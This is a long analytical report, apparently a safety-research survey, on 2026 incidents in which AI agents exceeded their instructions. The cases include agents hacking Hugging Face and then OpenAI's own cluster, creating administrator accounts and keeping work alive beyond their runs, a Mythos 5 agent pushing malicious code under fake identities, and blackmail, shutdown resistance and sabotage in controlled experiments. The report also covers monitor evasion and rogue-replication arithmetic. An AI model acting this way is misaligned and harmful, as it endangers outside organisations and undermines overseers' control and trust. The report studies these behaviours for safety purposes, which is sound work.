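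About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. One Sol agent repeated the break-in on a different server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The incident therefore did not depend entirely on an unusual experimental model, although customers get Sol with safeguards that were switched off for the test.

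Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. They had been inside for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

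On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found keys that the earlier agents had left in the package store. They used the keys to regain administrator access inside OpenAI, and agents then took control of a research computing cluster. An alert that day finally set off a full investigation. On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 it said publicly that its models were responsible. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

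### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. The investigators' evidence suggests a different main motive. They studied 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and had an AI system label the reasons for joining in each agent's written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

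| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the scoring worked. The investigators' explanation is more convincing than OpenAI's August account, which still lists looking up solutions as a primary cause, because agents that could already work out every flag had little need to look up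 solutions.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the test.

Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its next step might harm real systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as though it had permission.

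Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The explanations in their reasoning were mundane: reporting the problem was not their task, or they saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could fix the second problem with little effort by giving every agent a way to report a problem and stop.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer tried to postpone its experiment for two hours to keep working on its own task. A coordinator replied that the result would save hundreds of others, and the volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

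Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that this kind of selflessness makes the agents "a scary foe". But the volunteers often had little to lose. Many had already seen their flag through the shortcut and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra described an agent that invented one of these experiments and then backed out of its own turn because it judged the risk to its task too high.

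Still, an agent that gave weight only to its own score would have had no reason to help once that score seemed lost. The agents apparently gave some weight to each other's success, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually put it above their own.

### What the shared environment contributed

The package store linked the agents in thousands of separate test runs into a group. Anything one agent discovered became available to the rest, and its notes remained after its run ended. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's results alone.

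Nobody asked the agents to cooperate in July, but their training had prepared them to use the store this way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and part of that training took place while the earlier message board was in use. Over one training run that contributed to the model, unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them both became more frequent. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of legitimate training in teamwork.

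Missing safeguards also contributed. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the agents' tendency to compromise the systems around them fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says that its monitoring of written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June responders let the run continue even though they had an alert and a correct explanation of it.

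### How far the agents left human direction

Hundreds of agents kept several projects going for days without human help, which is a very high degree of autonomy in the first sense, unattended work. Their judgement was much worse than their persistence, because the whole effort rested on a false belief about the scorer. The attack was also plainly out of scope, because OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one program.

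The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, within budgets that OpenAI had set, so they were not self-sustaining. They took over machines elsewhere, but the published accounts describe them using those machines to relay requests, store files and run commands, not to run a copy of the model.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody outside OpenAI has explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some agents may also have been losing interest, because the search had turned up little about the scorer. In the final hours, one agent that was still running took an error message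 to mean that a server was busy and decided to wait for it to recover.

When the agents tried to outlast their runs, they were mostly trying to preserve their work. The board's founder passed its notes to a successor. Others left small programs that would report on the scoring after their runs ended. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The volunteer that asked for two more hours did so to work on its task, which fits the view that an agent has a reason to keep running only until its job is done.

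The group's aim, however, outlasted any single job. The message board kept it going, much as a daily scheduler with saved notes would, though nobody had designed the board to do this. The agents of July 19 benefited from work by agents that no longer existed. But the board could not start new agents; OpenAI did that each time it launched another batch of tests.

METR's term "rogue deployment" only partly fits. OpenAI had approved the runs and knew the agents were running, but for most of July it did not know what they were doing.

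### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied the period from July 7 to 13 almost exclusively. Their agreement excluded the training that produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

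The investigators needed AI to help read the transcripts because there were around 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so they may have made the deception look milder, or the teamwork more impressive, than it was. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident they would have caught it. The agents under test had also tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the scorer, and had succeeded in some small trials.

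The broad facts are much more certain than the details. The messages survive, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence from their own systems, and the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The investigators' understanding of the group improved with each visit, and until the third they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the projects rather than an agent's name.

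### Cotra's comparison with a takeover

The most quoted judgement of the incident comes from a post Ajeya Cotra published on her own Substack in late August, not from the joint report. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reprints the main passage. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with agents taking over the AI company. Her starting point for that estimate was the reward hacking that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file.

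Cotra thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group running inside their developer. The group might then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She expected agents to be able to set up such a group within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

The 50% figure is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The jump from one agent to 1,200 is enormous in scale and cooperation, but some of it came from OpenAI's decisions to run so many agents at once, let them share a store and leave their reasoning unmonitored. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have prevented the break-in, a more careful company could have avoided much of that jump without changing the model. The agents had moved much less towards having lasting aims of their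 own. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found that they rarely tried to hide from people.

The events of July 19 are the best evidence for Cotra's view. A newer group of agents, running on a different model, used what an earlier group had left to gain control of part of their developer's systems. This is a crude version of one of the steps she describes, though nothing published shows that the two groups shared a plan.

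The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer also quotes, argued that public evidence could not rule out that, after July 12, agents had set up lasting hidden deployments inside OpenAI or copied their own weights out. He doubted that they had, because the consequences would have been obvious by then. But agents trying to keep running would have had a reason to avoid obvious consequences, which weakens his argument. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster and shut down the research model, and these are better reasons for doubt, but the outside investigators did not examine either step.

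## Why agents act outside their instructions, and how often

Agents under test attacked several organisations in 2026, including Hugging Face. By early August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and Google confirmed some in September. The set-ups differed a good deal, which helps explain why agents overstep. The cases are much less useful for estimating how often they do, because nearly all come from tests that made overstepping likely.

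### The UK test

In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well models can hack. Each agent had to find protected data on one of the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
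|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%). Runs are a better guide than actions here because most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, and even that is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

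AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people. Errors in some prompts also led agents to wrongly conclude that the task could not be solved within its limits. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

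In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent came across a real open-source project and apparently took it for part of the exercise, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, invented people to vouch for it and wrote to the maintainers under false names. A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in a closed environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this and used one of its invented users to back up the denial. A maintainer refused the change.

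The agent briefly had access to the suspicious user's closed environment, but AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the agent had been working on the project for more than a day. None of the agents broke out of AISI's sandbox or attacked its systems, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

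### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The AI security laboratory Irregular had built the tests. The agents' prompts described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the test machines to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

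Three models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose other systems the agent then entered. Early in the run, the agent had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
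- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out later that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

Meta's incident was an accident of the same kind. CTV News reports that a mistake by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and adds that it changed the other company's internal systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular replied that the model had not escaped a sandbox and that the attack was not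 sophisticated. Meta has not named the company or disclosed whether the model exposed any data. The case adds to the number of incidents, but without the model's reasoning or exact instructions, it is little help in explaining them.

Irregular's tests also led to an incident with OpenAI models, where the fictional target again had a real company's web address, and to three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May. According to Google, as quoted by Willison, Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

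Marius Hobbhahn's view is that the behaviour is hard to train away. These cases support that view less strongly than the number of companies involved would suggest, because four of the developers were using the same testing company, and at least two of them ran into the same kind of clash between a fictional name and a real one. The better comparison is between models that reacted differently to similar accidents.

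Some later cases involved no break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that in May and August, agents that Anthropic was testing filed 20 visa applications on a US government website, and that a fabricated homicide report also went to the Philadelphia authorities during a test. Nobody had processed the applications by the time they came to light. A false report can still waste police time, and sending one takes no hacking skill.

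### Rates from controlled tests

Anthropic has measured how often its models overstep in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two newer models' rates are about a twelfth of Mythos 5's, a big improvement, but the difference between them is too small to mean much.

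A second set of tests recreated parts of the summer's incidents. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Anthropic puts Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at roughly 30%. The rate for Mythos 5 is 21%, 39% or 80% depending on the test, because the tests measure different actions in different situations.

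The lower rates of newer models may come from better training, or from the models being better at recognising tests. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation, because when it added more alignment exercises to training, one of the habits behind the incidents became less common on a test the models had not trained on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

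Models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These numbers come from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little information about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

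Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. In the 2026 recreations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects a test of its character, but less reason to hold back if it thinks the company it is attacking is simulated. Correcting a measured rate for test suspicion requires knowing which of these effects is larger.

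### Why ordinary use has no known rate

In their tests, AISI and Anthropic switched off filters that customers' agents normally run with. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The tests also asked agents to attack something, and some of the tasks had no permitted solution. Serious attacks on outsiders should therefore be rarer in everyday work than in the tests. But the tests provide little evidence about more ordinary kinds of overstepping, such as the agent that deleted a company's database while doing a routine job. Filters built to detect hacking would not necessarily stop that.

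Incidents are hard to count because a company has to look for them, recognise them and then disclose them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Outside researchers were the first to report that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on public wikis. The count could become more complete now that the White House has imposed a reporting mandate. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traces the mandate to Anthropic's incidents with government systems.

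Calculating a rate also requires a count of the relevant runs. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but those runs came from a particular collection of hacking tests, and in most of them the agent may never have had the chance to reach a real company. For ordinary use, even counting the runs is hard, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's separate requests belong to the same agent.

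A random sample of sessions would give better data. If reviewers checked *n* randomly chosen sessions and found no out-of-scope action, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 3/*n*. Showing that agents overstep in fewer than one session in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 sessions, or twice as many if reviewers noticed only half of the cases. Other models would do most of the reviewing, and people would check what they flag. Customers would have to agree to the review, and the sample would have to include long sessions, where an agent has more time to run out of permitted options.

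### Three earlier experiments

Before agents attacked real organisations, the evidence that they might overstep came from invented situations.

Apollo Research published the first of the best-known experiments in December 2024. It gave each model a goal, then let the model discover in its working files that its developers had other plans, such as replacing it. Five models schemed in at least one scenario, for instance by trying to switch off oversight or secretly putting errors into their work. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. The main objection is that most of the prompts told the model to pursue its goal no matter what, so the models that schemed showed they were capable of it but were also doing roughly what the prompt asked. Apollo's strongest answer was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test, to avoid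 losing its abilities, even when the prompt gave it no goal.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported on 16 models in its agentic misalignment study. In the best-known scenario, an agent handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, a rate that applies only to this scenario. Models did such things less often when told not to, but some still did them. Critics objected that the researchers had closed off most other ways out and left the compromising facts in plain view, so that blackmail looked like the next step in the story.

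In Palisade's simpler shutdown experiments, from the same year, a model worked through a list of arithmetic problems and, partway through, received a warning that the computer would shut down before it could finish. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and no guidance on which mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

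*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) used this method again with newer models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team.

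Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until they found failures, partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. They warn against treating the results as a ranking. The scenario also gave the agent its motive, because the agent read about its own earlier objections in the company's messages.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The recent incidents and the older experiments suggest four reasons why an agent might act outside its instructions. It may pursue the task so persistently that it disregards limits. The limits may be unclear. It may believe that the people and systems it affects are fictional. Or it may have aims of its own.

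| Explanation | When overstepping should be most common | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Determined pursuit of the task | When the permitted route fails | Finishing, or an acceptable way to give up |
| Unclear limits | When the prompt leaves the scope open | A plain statement of the scope |
| Belief that the situation is fictional | When the surroundings look staged | Good evidence that they are real |
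| Aims of the agent's own | When overstepping serves those aims, whether or not it helps the task | Different training, or safeguards that don't rely on the model |

The inequality used earlier for instrumental convergence, Δ*p* × *V* > *C*, makes the differences sharper. Determination makes *V*, the weight on finishing, large. An unclear limit makes *C*, the weight on staying within the limit, small, because the agent may not recognise that it is breaking anything, and so does the belief that nobody real will get hurt. An aim of the agent's own adds a new term, *W*, for what the action is worth to the agent apart from the task:

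Δ*p* × *V* + *W* > *C*

If *W* is zero, an agent has no reason to overstep when doing so wouldn't raise its chance of finishing the task (Δ*p* = 0). The clearest sign of the fourth explanation is therefore an agent that keeps overstepping when this can't help the task.

### Determination and unclear limits

AISI thinks the underlying reason the agents in its test overstepped their instructions was to complete the task. Other evidence is consistent with this. In the workplace tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, models took a forbidden shortcut about nine times as often when the official procedure was blocked. At OpenAI, the agents' message board was mostly about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

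Determination can't fully explain why agents overstep, though. In AISI's test, 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs stayed within scope, and some agents overstepped when the intended route was open. An agent whose only goal is to finish should also stop when offered an acceptable way out. Some of Anthropic's agents looked for a way out. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. The scaffold seems to have caused part of that persistence by keeping the agent going after it had tried to quit, and operators can fix that without retraining a model.

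Unclear limits are the best explanation for the Opus 4.7 incident. The model assumed that a company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and the model could reach it. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the original transcript, a technique called resampling, and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead with the attack much less often. The change in o3's behaviour when the shutdown instruction became clear fits the same explanation.

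The Hugging Face agents do not fit this explanation. Some of them wrote that their instructions covered only one target and joined the attack anyway. It is also unclear how much a prompt should have to spell out. AISI hadn't told its agents not to deceive strangers because, until then, it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Most people would consider that limit obvious, and an agent that needs a written rule for every such case will eventually face a case for which nobody thought to write one.

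### Whether the agents thought it was a game

Anthropic relied on the third explanation in its first account, in July. The prompts had described Claude's situation as a simulation, and Claude kept writing that it was in one, so Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It withdrew that claim after closer study, and now thinks it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

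Anthropic's researchers altered the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then resampled the model's responses. The model admitted more often that its actions might cause harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent in the incident had been. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task made it misread that evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

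AISI's researchers found the same pattern in simulated versions of their own test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar but weaker in other developers' models.

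The third explanation is still right in some cases. Gemini stopped each time it concluded that a company was real, and so did Anthropic's internal research model. That model may have stopped only by chance, though, because it carried on attacking in most of the reruns from the same transcript. Mythos 5's belief that nothing real was at stake looks more like a product of its determination than a separate cause. The belief also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

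### Aims of the agent's own

Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. The agent in the UK test did deceive people, but they were strangers who stood between it and the answer. So far as anyone has shown, *W* was close to zero in all of these cases.

The best evidence for aims that go beyond the task comes from the simulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro spoiled an experiment it had objected to, although doing so didn't help with its assigned work. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 was working on a founder's laptop, concluded that the founder was defrauding investors, and warned them after the founder had told it to stop. The agent acted on its own judgement against its user's instructions. Many people would approve of the warning, but the same willingness to act would be a problem if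 the agent had misread the accounts.

In both scenarios, the files given to the agent contained a ready-made reason to act. The results show that models can pick up an aim from their surroundings and follow it against instructions, but not that they bring a lasting aim to every task, as Bengio and colleagues fear. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. The suspicion made no clear difference, but the numbers are too small to rule one out.

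Determination may itself be such an aim. If training has left a model with a general drive to get the expected answer, that drive will look like loyalty to the task until the operator changes or cancels the task. A determined but obedient agent would then drop the old goal at once, while an agent that values the answer for its own sake would have a reason to keep going.

### An experiment with four switches

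Anthropic's resampling work has tested some of these causes one at a time. A fuller experiment would vary four things independently in copies of the same long task: whether the permitted route works, whether the prompt states the limits, whether the agent has clear evidence that outsiders are real, and whether overstepping would help at all. Running each of the 16 combinations 25 times would give 400 runs, so the effect of each factor could be measured by comparing 200 runs with the other 200. That is about enough to detect a fall in overstepping from 20% to 10%, though testing how the factors interact would take more runs.

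If blocking the permitted route had by far the largest effect, determination would be the main cause. If stating the limits removed nearly all the overstepping, operators could solve much of the problem by writing better prompts. If evidence that the situation was real had a large effect, that would support the third explanation, as long as the agents also read that evidence correctly when they saw it out of context. If agents kept overstepping when it didn't help with the task, that would point to the fourth, although the researchers would have to check that the agents knew it didn't help.

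The hardest part of such an experiment is giving the agent evidence that the situation is real. In a simulation that evidence is false, and a good model may notice. A company could instead volunteer some of its own working systems as the bystander, with copies of the data and staff ready to cut the agent off. The agent would then have true evidence that it was dealing with a real organisation, and a real choice about whether to stop. To look for lasting aims, the researchers would cancel the task partway through, move the same model to unrelated work, and check whether its out-of-scope actions continued to serve the same goal.

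## Whether agents running without permission could last

An agent achieves little by starting a copy of itself if somebody soon removes the copy. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considers how such copies might survive and multiply. In its scenario, a capable model leaves its developer's control through theft, open publication or escape. Copies of the model then obtain money and computing power, multiply, and withstand attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

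METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying them, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At current prices, a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for at least $24 a day, so $200 million a year would pay for up to about 23,000 running copies. METR also doubted that authorities could shut down a group of agents that competently hid where it ran.

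Even so, METR gave the threat lower priority than others at the time. That ranking is defensible because a model able to support itself in secret would also be useful to criminals, who could do much of the same damage sooner without needing it to be independent.

A year later, in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as a model's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to keep others from shutting it down. It judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to reach this point within six months, partly because even a deliberately pessimistic projection put their 50% time horizon at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too little. It also expected that agents working against police and fraud investigators would need to be far more reliable than benchmarks require.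 Agents that could do hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party.

The first of those reasons is now mostly out of date. In May 2026, the best models reached 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure, so nobody can use those tasks to confirm that the models are still below 20 hours. The argument about reliability holds up better, since agents are still weakest at keeping a system running.

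### How fast defenders would have to work

Whether a population of copies lasts depends on how fast it grows and how fast people remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy earns $30 a day and costs $20 a day to run, and that setting up a new copy costs $50. Each copy then has $10 a day to spare, which pays for 0.2 of a new copy. If defenders remove copies at a rate *d* per day, a population that starts at *N*₀ will after *t* days be

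*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((0.2 − *d*) × *t*)

When *d* is 0.1, the population doubles in about seven days (ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9). When *d* is 0.25, it halves in about fourteen days. It holds steady at 0.2, because the average copy then lasts five days, which is how long it takes to earn enough to pay for a replacement. Defenders therefore need to remove the average copy before it has paid for its replacement, but they don't have to find every copy that quickly.

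Small changes in earnings matter as much as large changes in enforcement:

| Earnings per copy per day | Removal rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.1 | Doubles in about 7 days |
| $30 | 0.25 | Halves in about 14 days |
| $24 | 0.1 | Halves in about 35 days |
| $40 | 0.25 | Doubles in about 5 days |

The few real figures are less favourable to the agents. Claude Opus 4.6's profits in the vending simulation would not have paid for a processor that can run even a much weaker model. On this rough comparison, a population of agents that earned money only by honest trade would shrink even if nobody tried to find it.

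An agent could avoid paying to run a model by stealing access to one. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit, as METR (2026) disclosed in a security update. Nothing suggests that an AI agent was responsible, but an agent with such a key could use a good model for free for a while. The victim would receive the bill and might notice the theft, so stolen access lowers running costs but probably raises the removal rate.

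The formula treats growth as smooth, which is misleading when there are only a few copies. Suppose each copy multiplies at a rate of 0.2 per day and is removed at a rate of 0.1 per day, both at random. A population that starts with one copy then has a 50% chance of dying out (0.1 / 0.2), while one that starts with ten has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰). The same effort is therefore far more effective in the first few days than a month later.

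Occasional large operations are also less effective than they look. If defenders remove 99% of the copies at once every 30 days and do nothing in between, a population growing at a rate of 0.2 a day multiplies about 400 times between operations, so it still ends each month about four times as large as it began. To shrink it, defenders would have to miss fewer than one copy in 400. In practice, growth would slow as copies competed for the same customers and the same poorly defended machines, so these calculations overstate the agents' growth.

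A shrinking population can also last if new copies keep arriving from outside. With *d* at 0.25 and five arrivals a day, the population settles at 100 (5 / 0.05). Something like this happened at OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of secret AI "civilizations" that started, were wiped out and started again over the summer. "Civilization" overstates what was a message board about test scores, but agents did rebuild the board after OpenAI wiped it. They could do so only because people kept starting new agents.

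*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. The arithmetic alone doesn't rule this out. One copy that doubled every seven days would become two million in about five months, roughly the number of devices in the criminal network Kimwolf. But earnings and removal rates would have to stay constant through 21 doublings in a row while many people tried to change them. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Human help would also make a lasting population of agents more likely.

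### What METR found inside four companies

An unauthorised agent inside an AI company doesn't have to pay for a model or processors, because the company already has both. Thousands of authorised agents may be running beside it. Redwood Research's post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the idea of a "rogue deployment" and classifies possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. An AI, a company insider or an outside hacker could start a rogue deployment.

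METR's Frontier Risk Report was the first attempt to assess this danger across several companies. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the companies on which non-public facts it could use before writing the public report. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, so it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a new product.

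METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a hidden group of agents would need most.

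On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so this conclusion depends mostly on real incidents and cheating in its own tests.

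The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so reading that reasoning was likely to expose misbehaviour. The companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and defeated existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Because an AI has to do much of its planning in writing, METR thought the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

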